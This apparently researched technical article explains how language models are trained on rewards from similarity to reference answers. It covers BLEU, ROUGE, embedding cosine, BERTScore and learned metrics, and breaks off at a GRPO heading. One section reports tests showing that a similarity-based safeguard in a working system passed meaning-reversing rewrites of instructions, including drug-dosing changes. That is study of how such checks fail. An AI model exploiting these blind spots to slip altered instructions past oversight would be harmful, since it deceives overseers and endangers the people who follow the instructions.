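# Learning from similarity to a reference answer: how it works and where it fails

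## Learning from the gap between an output and a known answer

Learning from similarity to a reference answer is a way of training machine-learning systems, most often language models, which are programs that generate text. The system answers a question that already has a stored answer. A second program measures how close the two texts are, and training adjusts the system to make closer answers more likely. Researchers have trained translation, summarisation and image-captioning systems this way, and more recently general-purpose assistants. The method appeals largely because stored answers are plentiful and a computer can compare texts without human help. But two texts can share nearly all their words and contradict each other, or share almost none and agree. How the comparison handles such cases determines whether the system learns correct answers or only familiar wording.

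Training repeats four steps. First, the system produces a candidate, which is one possible output for the prompt. Some systems compose the candidate, while others pick it from a list. Second, a similarity measure compares the candidate with the reference answer. This measure can be any function that takes two texts and returns a number for how close they are. Third, that number becomes the reward, which training tries to increase. Fourth, the reward is used to adjust the system's internal settings so that candidates like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

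Suppose a system is asked "How long do I hard-boil an egg?", with "About ten minutes" as the reference answer, and produces three candidates: "Ten minutes or so", "Boil it for ten to twelve" and "About two minutes". A crude similarity measure might score each candidate by the share of its words that also occur in the reference answer. "Ten minutes or so" scores two out of four, "Boil it for ten to twelve" one out of six, and "About two minutes" two out of three, so the only wrong answer scores highest. If training favours whatever beats the average of the three, the system becomes more likely to answer "About two minutes" and less likely to give the good advice to boil for ten to twelve. This happens even though the measure works as designed, because it counts shared words and doesn't check whether the answer is correct.

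Working systems follow the same steps with better measures. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) had a language model write eight responses to each prompt. An encoder turned each response and the human-written answer into lists of numbers meant to represent their meaning, and the reward was the closeness of the two lists. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to a commercial training service, describes the cycle as "sample, grade, update". It also warns that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot improve this way, and that a model that already gets full marks has nothing to gain. Both limits exist because the reward can only shift the odds among responses that the model already produces.

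This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score for the result and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model being trained is called the policy, and one can picture it as a probability for every output it might give to a prompt. People sometimes call such systems self-learning. The term is accurate in that they learn from feedback on their own attempts, but it can wrongly suggest that they work out for themselves what a good answer is. The reference answer comes from a person or another model, and if it is wrong, the system will learn the error as efficiently as it would have learned a correct answer.

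### What "ground truth" can mean

Engineers often call the stored answer the ground truth, a term that conflates three things. The first is the stored text itself, which is three words long in the egg example. The second is the set of answers a competent reader would accept, which includes "ten to twelve minutes" and many other phrasings. The third is the truth, in this case how long heat takes to set a yolk, which varies with the size of the egg and the altitude of the kitchen regardless of the stored answer.

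Datasets usually contain only a small part of the set of acceptable answers, as image captioning shows. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) used a dataset with five captions for each picture, which is a lot for the field. They drew one of the five for training but counted the best match among all five in the test. A caption close to one of the other four could therefore score low in training and get full credit in the test.

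The stored answer can also differ from the facts. OpenAI's guide uses the example of a fictional company, Copernicus, whose security policy covers the encryption of stored data but doesn't mention data in transit. When asked whether the company encrypts data in transit, the model should answer "needs review". That is the right answer about the document, but a real company would either encrypt the data or not, so a flat "yes" might well be true. The guide's grading examples give such a "yes" half marks for assuming too much. They give "Data is not encrypted in transit" a zero and label it factually incorrect, although the policy doesn't settle the matter either way. The guide therefore treats an unsupported claim as a false one, even in a short and careful example.

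OpenAI advises developers to give qualified experts the same instructions and information as the model, have them work independently, and see whether their answers converge. If they don't, a single stored answer cannot represent all the good ones, and there is little point in measuring how far an output is from one expert's wording. Even when the experts agree, their answer may be wrong.

### From copying words to scoring whole answers

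The usual way to learn from stored answers skips the loop altogether. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a model to reproduce the reference answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the model receives the reference text up to that point and assigns a probability to the token that comes next. Training then minimises

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

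where wₜ is the token at position t of the reference answer and the sum runs over all positions. The loss is small when the model finds each reference token probable, given the reference tokens before it. Researchers call this teacher forcing, since the correct text stands in for the model's own words throughout. It is cheap and stable, and Wang and colleagues grant it both virtues while objecting that it leaves no room for exploration.

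When the model writes alone, it must continue from its own earlier words, which may be wrong or merely unusual. In training, it continued only from text in the training data, never from its own predictions. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias. One odd word makes the context a little unfamiliar, which makes the next word more likely to be wrong, and the text can drift.

Researchers disagreed for years about how much the drift matters. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) cite work on both sides and propose a way to measure it. If a model makes an average error of ε per token when it reads reference text, its total error over T tokens of its own writing lies between Tε, if mistakes do not cause more mistakes, and T²ε in the worst case. They tested this on a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 20,000 prompts and texts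 of up to 512 tokens, and found that accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. When the model always chose the most probable next token, it made about 61 per cent more errors than it would have without accumulation. With random sampling, it made about 39 per cent more.

Arora and colleagues used another copy of GPT-2, tuned on Wikipedia text, to determine the right next token, so the experiment measures drift from a second small model and only indirectly from good writing. We can probably infer little from the percentages about far larger current models. The problem is still easy to miss in those models, though, because perplexity, the standard score for language models, averages the error per token on reference text and so cannot measure mistakes that accumulate only when the model writes by itself.

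An obvious fix is to mix some of the model's own words into its input during training. A method called Data as Demonstrator does this, but its target at each step is still the word at the same position in the reference. Ranzato and colleagues give an example of how this fails, in which the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" a second time. Detecting that the sentence was already finished and nearly right requires evaluating the whole output rather than comparing it position by position.

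Another reason Ranzato and colleagues scored whole outputs was that training and evaluation used different measures. Training raised the probability of each next reference word, but researchers judged the finished systems by BLEU or ROUGE, which count the short word sequences an output shares with a reference. A model could therefore improve on one measure without improving on the other. Ordinary training cannot raise BLEU directly, because a tiny change in a model's settings usually leaves its chosen words, and therefore the score, unchanged. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the final score. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) uses "exposure bias" for both this mismatch and the drift. It seems better to distinguish them because they can occur separately. Data as Demonstrator, for example, exposes the model to its own words but still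 trains it one word at a time.

MIXER, the method Ranzato and colleagues proposed, treats the model as a policy, each next word as an action, and BLEU or ROUGE as a reward that arrives when the text is complete. With a vocabulary of roughly 10,000 words, a model that starts from random choices almost never produces a sentence worth rewarding, and they could not get training from such a start to work in any reasonable time. So they first trained the model to copy, then applied the reward to the last two or three words of each sequence, and extended it a few words at a time until it covered the whole sequence.

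On translation, this raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 compared with copying alone, and on image captions from 27.8 to 29.16. On news headlines, it raised ROUGE from 13.01 to 16.22. But the headline model trained for ROUGE scored only 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of plain copying and the 9.32 of a model trained for BLEU. A gain on one measure came with a loss on the other, even though both count overlap with the same reference headlines. The experiment is good evidence that training on a measure raises that measure, but much weaker evidence that the headlines improved, since the test scores were themselves BLEU and ROUGE.

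The reward in this loop can come from sources other than counting shared words, and several are now common. Developers can collect people's choices between pairs of outputs and train a reward model to predict them. The model then scores new outputs, usually without a reference answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker decides whether an answer is correct, for instance by running a program against tests or checking the result of a sum. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score or compare outputs, with or without a reference answer. These methods overlap. In mathematics, as Gehrmann observes, models that provide the reward largely match the generated answer against the stored one, which makes them strict similarity measures.

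### One function in two uses

Ranzato and colleagues chose BLEU and ROUGE as rewards because these were the scores they would report at the end. The function is the same in both uses, but people read an evaluation score to make a decision, while training uses a reward to update the model, which changes its later outputs.

Commercial tools let developers use the same measures to test a model and to train it. OpenAI's *Graders* documents functions that compare an output with a reference answer and return a grade from 0 to 1. They include exact matching, approximate string matching, BLEU and ROUGE, and developers can use them for either purpose. But OpenAI offers cosine similarity between embeddings, the kind of measure Wang and colleagues used as their reward, only for testing. Microsoft lists the same overlap measures for training, and its separate list of evaluation tools adds cosine similarity.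 OpenAI is withdrawing its tools. It will shut down its graders for testing on 30 November 2026 and, according to its *Deprecations* page, existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

Gehrmann found that papers on evaluation metrics and papers on reward models rarely cite each other. For each year from 2021 to 2025, he took up to 300 papers from each field, with about 10,000 citations per field per year. He then searched the titles and abstracts of the cited works for "metric" to identify work on metrics, and for "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" to identify work on reward models. Citations from one field to the other made up less than 10 per cent of the total. Reward-model papers cited work from their own field almost 40 per cent of the time, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for metric papers.

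Gehrmann acknowledges that his method is rough. "Policy" also matches many papers on general reinforcement learning, so the 40 per cent is probably too high, while a paper about a metric is missed if its abstract never uses the word. But the pattern held when he used only the top 100 or 200 papers, and cross-citations would still be a small minority if there were twice as many. He also points out that the prominent 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences, cites none of the earlier research on reinforcement learning for text generation, where people had already run into the weaknesses of imperfect rewards.

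The separation has a drawback, though Gehrmann's own test of it gave mixed results. He ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric that is tiny by current standards, on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that human raters preferred. From English into Chinese, it was correct 86 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for GPT-4o, a much larger general model. From Chinese into English, it was correct 59 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for GPT-4o. An old metric clearly can't replace a newer judge in every case, but the benchmark's designers had called for more sophisticated methods without trying this existing one.

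Gehrmann nonetheless advises against merging the two fields because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A team that trains on BLEU can't rely on its BLEU score to show whether the answers improved, so it needs another way to check.

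## How similarity between two texts is measured

BLEU and ROUGE are two of many similarity measures. Such measures range from strict ones that reward only the reference answer's wording to loose ones that aim to reward any wording with the same meaning.

For example, a stored reference answer about a medicine might read "The drug is safe for children under five." Candidate A, "The drug is not safe for children under five", reverses the advice by adding one word. Candidate B, "Kids younger than five can take it safely", gives the same advice as the reference answer but shares only the word "five" with it. If the reference answer is right, a useful reward should score B far above A. The calculations below ignore capitals and punctuation.

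### Counting shared words

Exact match is the strictest measure. It gives 1 if the candidate and the reference answer are identical and 0 otherwise, so A and B both score 0. A near miss scores the same as nonsense, and so does a correct answer in different words. Exact match suits answers with only one acceptable form, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Even equal numbers can fail to match if they are written differently, like "0.5" and "1/2", so mathematical answers need a separate check for equivalence.

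Edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one text into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or replaces one unit (a character or a word). If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i units of the candidate and the first j units of the reference, then

D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + k ],

where k is 0 if unit i of the candidate equals unit j of the reference, and 1 if not. The count starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. To get a similarity between 0 and 1, one divides the final distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. Counted in words, A needs one deletion and scores 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. B needs all eight words replaced and scores 0. Every change costs the same, so removing "not" is no more expensive than removing "the".

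BLEU, which dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation, looks at n-grams, or sequences of n adjacent words. For each n from 1 to 4 it takes a precision,

pₙ = (candidate n-grams that also occur in the reference) / (all n-grams in the candidate),

and a repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it. The score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate. Without it, a candidate could get a perfect score with only two or three words that are likely to appear in the reference.

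For A the four precisions are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6, and BLEU comes to about 0.60. B has one matching word out of eight and no matching pair, so the product of its precisions is 0, and so is its score. Many programs smooth the zeros by adding a small count, which raises B's score slightly but leaves it far below A's. BLEU also ignores synonyms and gives every n-gram of the same length equal weight. A related metric, chrF, compares sequences of characters, which helps with word endings. *Beyond surface form* (2025) points out that BLEU gives no credit for matching "quick" with "quickly", while chrF gives some.

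ROUGE comes from summarisation, where researchers wanted to know how much of the reference a summary covers. ROUGE-1 counts m, the number of shared words, and computes

P = m / (words in candidate), R = m / (words in reference), F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A contains all eight words of the reference and one more, so P is 8/9, R is 1 and F1 is 0.94. For B, P and R are both 1/8 and F1 is 0.125. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word-level F1, under that name, as a reward. A model guesses the instruction behind a response, and the reward is the F1 between the guess and the real instruction.

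ROUGE-1 ignores word order. ROUGE-L takes some account of it by replacing m with the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. This doesn't change the score for A and B, but it does for an example in *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025). "The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger bites the snake" contain the same words, so their ROUGE-1 is 1, while their ROUGE-L is 0.6. But "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", which describes the same event as the first sentence, scores only 0.15 against it on either measure. *Sentence Smith* automatically generates sentences that are worded like the original but differ in meaning. A program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph (by adding a negation or an antonym, for example) and writes out a new sentence. The paper generated more than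 13,000 sentences this way, and in samples of 100 per dataset, two annotators agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98 per cent of cases.

### Comparing vectors

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that RLSR compared, are an attempt to get past wording. Each is a vector for a text or a single word, and training tends to place similar meanings close together. Closeness usually means cosine similarity,

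cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

BERTScore applies this word by word. The network gives each token a vector that depends on its sentence, so "bank" gets one vector beside a river and another beside a loan. Each token in the reference is then paired with its closest partner in the candidate, and the other way round:

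Recall (R) is the average, over all tokens in the reference, of each token's highest cosine similarity to any token in the candidate, computed from the token embeddings. Precision (P) is the same average taken over the candidate's tokens, with each one compared to the tokens in the reference.

F1 combines the two as before. "Kids" can now get credit for matching "children", which should raise B's score. The formula does much less to lower A's score. If "not" matches nothing and the other eight words match perfectly, P is 8/9, R is 1 and the score is 0.94, the same as ROUGE-1. The score can fall further only to the extent that "not" also shifts the vectors of the words around it.

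The alternative, which RLSR used, is to encode each whole text as a single vector and take the cosine of the two vectors. Tokens are no longer paired, so an answer can differ from the reference in length and structure and still score well. But every vector has the same length, however long the text, and any detail the encoder fails to represent, such as a single changed fact, has no effect on the score.

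Raw values on these scales easily mislead people. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) compared answers from four models with reference summaries. Cosine similarity was between 99.1 and 99.5 per cent, BERTScore between 83.3 and 84.8 per cent, and BLEU-1, which uses only single words, between 0.57 and 7.58 per cent. The paper concludes that the models express the right meaning in different words. That may be true, but cosine similarity was near the top of its scale for all four models and varied by less than half a point, so it could also reflect mainly the shared topic. The paper acknowledges that two texts can be close in this sense without one following from the other.

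BERTScore has a partial remedy called baseline rescaling. If b is the average score of unrelated sentence pairs, the rescaled score is (F1 − b) / (1 − b), so an unrelated pair scores near 0. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026) warns that rescaled values are noticeably lower than the usual ones, which matters when comparing scores between papers. Rescaling does not change the ranking of the texts being scored.

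### Learning the score from human ratings

One can also let people define closeness. BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained to predict the ratings that people gave to earlier outputs. BLEURT takes the candidate and the reference, and COMET, built for translation, also takes the source sentence. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, describe a small metric of this kind, PrefBERT, whose arithmetic is easy to follow. Human ratings s from 1 to 5 become targets r = (s − 1)/4. The network reads the reference and the candidate together, turns the pair into a vector h, and predicts

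r̂ = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on about 19,000 rated examples adjusts the weights to minimise the average of (r̂ − r)².

This formula has no term for overlap or negation. Whether such a metric penalises the "not" in candidate A depends on whether the rated examples contained enough similar reversals and whether the raters caught them.

Metrics trained on human ratings also depend on the reference. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) tested one such metric, COMET, on 6,902 translation examples in 14 language directions. The average score was 0.88 with matching inputs, 0.84 when the source sentence was replaced, and 0.45 when the reference was replaced. Replacing the reference had the larger effect in 6,870 of the examples. COMET's score depends mostly on agreement with the reference, even though COMET also receives the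 source text, which would be enough to judge whether a translation is right.

### Tests with reversed meanings

Controlled tests can show whether embeddings fix the problem in the drug example. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports the test closest to this example. It examines a safeguard from a working software system that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. *Beyond surface form* also gives 0.60 as a rule of thumb, above which two texts generally count as highly similar.

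Frias tested the safeguard on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. They scored between 0.832 and 0.9997. One replaced "withhold" with "administer" in instructions to staff about giving a study drug to participants with chest tightness, and it scored 0.96. Fifteen faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so the two ranges overlap almost entirely and moving the threshold would have helped very little.

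Frias calculated how often a faithful rewrite scored above a damaging one, and the result depended on the type of change. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In two sets of texts, the figures were 43 and 44 per cent for negations, 16 and 7 per cent for changed quantities and units, and 0 and 12.5 per cent for "must" weakened to "should". The damaged version nearly always scored as the closer one when a dose was wrong or a rule was softened, which made these changes more dangerous here than negation, the weak point of embeddings that people usually cite.

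A wider comparison used nine encoder configurations and 20 original statements. Each statement had a reversal in nearly the same words and a faithful restatement in new words, as with candidates A and B. In all 180 cases, the reversal was closer to the original than the restatement was.

Frias warns against concluding from this that embeddings cannot represent negation. The reversals shared about 72 per cent of their words with the original and the restatements about 6 per cent, so the test could not separate the effect of meaning from that of wording. In a second test, Frias compared each reversal with a paraphrase that was equally close to the original in wording. The two best encoders ranked the paraphrase higher in 79 to 90 per cent of comparisons, while the encoder from the working system stayed near chance. Some encoders therefore do detect the reversal, but a large difference in wording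 outweighs it.

The unmatched comparison seems more relevant to a reward, because a policy's candidates aren't matched for overlap with the reference answer, and near-copies will compete with free restatements. One correction is to use word overlap along with the cosine. Frias fitted such a rule to the overlap-matched texts and tested it on the two sets of rewrites from the safeguard test, where guessing would score 0.5. The rule scored 0.75 on the first set but only 0.53 on the second, which was written in a separate session.

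Frias also tested an evaluator from LlamaIndex, a software toolkit, that counts an answer as correct when its cosine similarity to the reference reaches 0.8. Depending on the encoder, it accepted between 42.5 and 85 per cent of wrong answers. It accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often.

These tests are small: the matched design has ten pairs per condition, labelled by one person, and a model generated the texts, mostly short software and clinical instructions. The results agree in direction with scattered evidence elsewhere. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that larger embedding models generally handle negation better,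 though in one model family the smaller version outperformed the larger one.

In a larger test of BERTScore and the learned metrics, *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) kept each machine translation fixed and damaged the reference, using 705 passages translated from English into German, Chinese and Korean. Adding or removing a negation in the reference raised the translation's score in only 2 to 7 per cent of passages, depending on the metric, so the metrics do respond to negation in the right direction.

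The penalty seems to depend more on how much text has changed than on how the change affects the meaning, even in a metric trained on human error ratings. Reversing the meaning lowered BERTScore by 0.011 on average, while typing errors in 30 per cent of the reference, which left the meaning intact, lowered it by 0.068. The falls were 5.3 and 13.0 points for chrF, and 1.2 and 6.2 for MetricX-24-XXL, a strong learned metric.

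The results for swapped names are harder to use. Kim and colleagues report that 98 per cent of translations scored higher on chrF when the reference named the wrong person or place, by 43 points out of 100 on average. Changing a name should normally reduce the number of matching characters, so such a large rise is hard to believe. A language model, GPT-5.5, wrote the altered references and may have changed more than the names. XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL scored translations higher against the wrong reference in 27 and 23 per cent of passages, but those figures come from the same altered references.

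### When one missing item decides the outcome

In all these tests, a person or a model has to decide which changes matter. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead measured whether a change matters by its effect on an AI agent that reads the text. They study world models, which are language models trained to predict the page an agent would see after an action, for example in a simulated online shop. Developers usually judge these predictions by their similarity to the real page.

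The experiment altered real pages in six ways, with 100 samples for each. To measure the effect, a fixed agent model assigned a probability to the action that had in fact come next, once with the real page and once with the altered one. The score depends on the gap,

−| ℓ(altered) − ℓ(real) |,

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of that action. Huang and colleagues converted the gap to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 1 means that the agent's support for the action did not change.

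| Change to the page | Support for the next action | Word F1 | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Order shuffled | 0.671 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.726 |
| Irrelevant content removed | 0.763 | 0.803 | 0.859 | 0.803 |
| Irrelevant content added | 0.845 | 0.891 | 0.892 | 0.891 |
| Random noise | 0.174 | 0.576 | 0.666 | 0.297 |
| Needed item removed | 0.100 | 0.961 | 0.974 | 0.961 |
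| "Random cross", a severe change | 0.091 | 0.598 | 0.763 | 0.511 |

Removing the product that the agent was about to click makes its next step impossible but leaves nearly all the text in place. All three text measures score this as a smaller error than removing products the agent didn't need. BERTScore uses contextual vectors, yet it gets this wrong just as a plain word count does. GPT-4o also got it wrong when it compared the pages' content without being told the next action. It gave 0.82 to the page missing the needed product and 0.47 to the page missing only products the agent didn't need.

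Huang and colleagues designed the support measure and also use it as a reward, so a separate check is useful. They tested whether the agent picked the same action on both pages. It did so in 60 per cent of cases after the harmless removal and in 37 per cent after the harmful one. This agrees with the support measure, though the difference is less pronounced. The check is noisy, since the agent picked the same action in only 74 per cent of cases when the page had not changed.

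### What correlation with human ratings can hide

Researchers usually justify a metric by its correlation with human ratings. If xᵢ is the metric's score for text i and yᵢ the human rating, Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ],

with x̄ and ȳ the averages. It is 1 when the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The usual case for BERTScore, as *COMPASS* (2026) puts it, is that it agrees with people much better than BLEU or ROUGE where paraphrase is common. Li and colleagues, the developers of PrefBERT, accept that it has done better than ROUGE but add that its reliability falls on newer datasets and models.

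A high correlation is evidence that better texts tend to get higher scores in the sample that people rated, but it is little help in detecting a kind of error that is rare in that sample. Suppose a metric agrees perfectly with people on 98 answers, whose ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and gives full marks to two more answers that people rate at 0. The correlation is still about 0.89.

The figures from Huang and colleagues show a similar effect. Across six of the seven rows, average word F1 correlates at about 0.90 with the agent's support for its next action, but the correlation drops to 0.60 when the row for the needed item is included. Seven averages are far too few for a serious estimate, but they show how much a metric's apparent quality can depend on whether the test includes the one change it scores badly.

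Averaging can also hide a metric's errors. Researchers often average scores over thousands of texts before comparing systems, so random errors on single texts largely cancel out. A systematic error also cancels out in the comparison if every system makes it equally often. Averaging across languages can hide differences between them. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, found that negation had a marked effect on COMET and BERTScore in Tamil and Telugu and much less in the other languages.

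A ranking of a dozen systems by their average scores can still be accurate when a few individual scores are absurd. But a reward applies to one candidate at a time, so a policy that happens to write candidate A receives the full 0.94 from ROUGE-1. Training may then make an error common even though it was rare in the rated sample.

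## How a similarity score changes later choices

A similarity score can change later outputs when it is used to train either a selector, which picks one of several candidates, or the generator, which writes them. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) point out in *LLM-Blender* that a selector can never do better than the best candidate on its list. Training the generator can produce better candidates, but it can also make bad ones more common. Both kinds of training need reference answers, which are not available once the system is in use, so a selector has to learn to predict the score a candidate would have received from the prompt and the candidate alone.

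### Choosing from a list

Statistical translation systems of the early 2000s gave each candidate translation e of a sentence f a total,

Σ λₘ hₘ(e, f),

where each hₘ is a feature, such as the fluency of the translation, and λₘ is its weight. The system output the candidate with the highest total. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed choosing the weights so that the winning candidates had the fewest errors when compared with reference translations.

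Small adjustments can't find these weights, for the same reason that ordinary training can't raise BLEU directly. *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010) explains that the error depends only on which candidate ranks first, so training has no slope to follow.

*Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Macherey, Och and colleagues, 2008) explains how the method avoids this problem. If the weights move in one direction by an amount γ, each candidate's total is a straight line in γ. The winner can change only where two lines cross, so testing one value of γ between each pair of neighbouring crossings covers every possible outcome. In the drug example, suppose candidate A, which wrongly says "not safe", has a total of 3 + γ, and candidate B, the correct paraphrase, has a total of 5 −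 γ. B wins when γ is below 1, and A wins when it is above 1. Since ROUGE-1 gives A the higher score, training on ROUGE-1 moves γ above 1, and the new weights then apply to every later sentence.

The program adds up the errors over all training sentences and picks the interval with the lowest total. It then translates the sentences again with the new weights, adds any new candidates to the lists and repeats until nothing changes. The program has to score every candidate, so a slow measure is an obstacle. Cer and colleagues needed about 24 hours to optimise a Chinese-to-English system for standard BLEU, and 393 hours for a version of edit distance that also recognises synonyms and paraphrases.

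Modern rerankers replace the handful of weights with a neural network. Liu and Liu (2021), in *SimCLS*, had a summarisation model called BART write 16 summaries of each news article. A second network encoded the article and each summary as vectors and used their cosine similarity as its score, h. ROUGE against the reference summary supplied the correct order, with S₁ the best. The main part of the training loss was

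Σ max(0, h(Sⱼ) − h(Sᵢ) + (j − i)λ),

summed over all pairs in which i ranks above j. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better summary leads by a margin, which is wider for summaries further apart in the ranking.

BART's usual output scored 44.39 on ROUGE-1, and the reranker's choice scored 46.67. Always picking the highest-scoring of the 16 candidates would have given 54.36, so the reranker achieved a little under a quarter of the possible gain. On a second dataset, with one-sentence summaries, it achieved about a tenth. Liu and Liu suggest that such short candidates differ too little in meaning for the choice to matter much.

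Jiang and colleagues took their candidates from 11 language models, because none was reliably the best. Vicuna, the most frequent winner, came first on only 21 per cent of 5,000 instructions. Their ranker takes the instruction and two candidates together, and learns to predict which candidate is closer to the reference answer according to BERTScore, BLEURT and a similar measure called BARTScore. Comparing candidates in pairs should make it easier to detect small differences, such as a single "not". But the ranker is still trained on similarity scores, so it could detect a mistaken "not" and still learn to rank that answer higher. To improve on the best candidate, they added a model that generates a new answer from the top three.

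Recent rerankers use much the same method with different targets. The reranker in *A Decoding Algorithm for Length-Control Summarization Based on Directed Acyclic Transformers* (2025) learns to pick the summary that shares the most words with the reference. *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* (2025) trains a model to write the full ranking of candidates by BERTScore.

Rerankers can compare candidate answers only after they have been generated. A router instead uses the question to choose which language model to ask, and *RouterEval* (2025) notes that only the chosen model then has to run. Developers usually train routers by checking each model's answers against reference answers, which *Routing with Generated Data* (2026) calls the standard paradigm. Without reference answers, developers can train the same routers on answers generated by another model, but the routers also learn from any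 errors in those answers.

The reward for a router can be strict or graded. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a router chooses among four expert models for questions about genomics and receives +1 if the chosen model answers correctly and −1 if it doesn't. *HierRouter* (2025) uses word-level F1 against the reference answer, and takes the highest value if there are several references. Routing doesn't always improve results. In one comparison in *Router-R1* (2025), a router that relied on similar past questions averaged an F1 of 0.366 over seven question-answering datasets, while always asking the largest model averaged 0.453.

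### When only the chosen answer gets a score

A developer with a stored reference answer can score every candidate on a list. A router in use sends each question to only one model, so it gets no information about how the others would have done. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine they play. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) describes routing as a series of rounds in which the router receives a question, picks a model and observes only that model's reward.

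This can trap a router that always picks the model with the best record. Suppose one model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and another 80 per cent, and the router tries each once. There is a 12 per cent chance that the weaker model answers correctly and the stronger one doesn't. The stronger model's average is then 0, and the weaker model's average stays above 0 however many questions it later gets wrong, so the router never sends the stronger model another question.

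The router therefore has to explore by sometimes choosing a model that doesn't currently look best. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) names two common methods. LinUCB adds a bonus to each model's estimated reward, with a larger bonus for less certain estimates, and picks the model with the highest total. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible reward for each model, based on the results so far, and picks the model with the highest draw. Under both methods, a model with one unlucky failure is likely to be tried again.

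*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives upper bounds on a router's regret, the reward it loses compared with making the best choices. For T questions, K models, d features describing each question and a feedback budget of m, the bound grows as dT/√m when the router sees every model's score and as dT√(K/m) when it sees only the chosen model's, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 16 models, the second bound is four times the first, and the router would need 16 times the feedback to bring it down to the same level. Because these are upper bounds, the difference in practice may be smaller.

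Stored reference answers let developers avoid the problem during training, but they have to run every model on every training question and score all the answers. They can't score everything a generator could write, because the number of possible texts is astronomically large. The generator gets scores only for the texts it writes, and it explores through randomness in choosing each word.

### Changing what the generator writes

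Training a generator on a similarity score means raising the expected reward,

J = Σ π(y | x) R(y),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes output y for prompt x, R(y) is the score, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. A small change in the model's settings shifts the probabilities slightly, so J changes smoothly even though ROUGE itself moves in jumps. There is now a slope to follow, which minimum error rate training lacked because it considered only the winning candidate.

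There are too many possible outputs to add up, so each method estimates J from a sample. Minimum risk training, an idea Gehrmann traces to 1974, takes several candidates, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and lowers the expected loss (for example, 1 minus the ROUGE score) over that set. Liu and Liu note that the number of sampled outputs limits the accuracy of this estimate.

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, can work with one candidate at a time. It changes the model's settings in the direction

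(R(y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x).

The part after the bracket is the direction that makes y more likely, the same direction supervised fine-tuning would take if y were the reference answer. The bracket determines the size of the step and whether it makes y more or less likely. The baseline b is a typical score for the prompt. Without it, training would push up the probability of every candidate that scored above 0, including B, which scored 0.125. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average direction of training, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled candidate, but a good one makes individual steps much less noisy.

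Self-critical training uses the model's own default answer as the baseline. The model produces this answer by always taking the most probable next token, and training makes a sampled candidate more likely only if it scores higher. Suppose the default answer to the drug question is "The drug is safe for children", which has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.857. Then A gets 0.941 − 0.857 = 0.084 and B gets 0.125 − 0.857 = −0.732.

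### The calculation in GRPO

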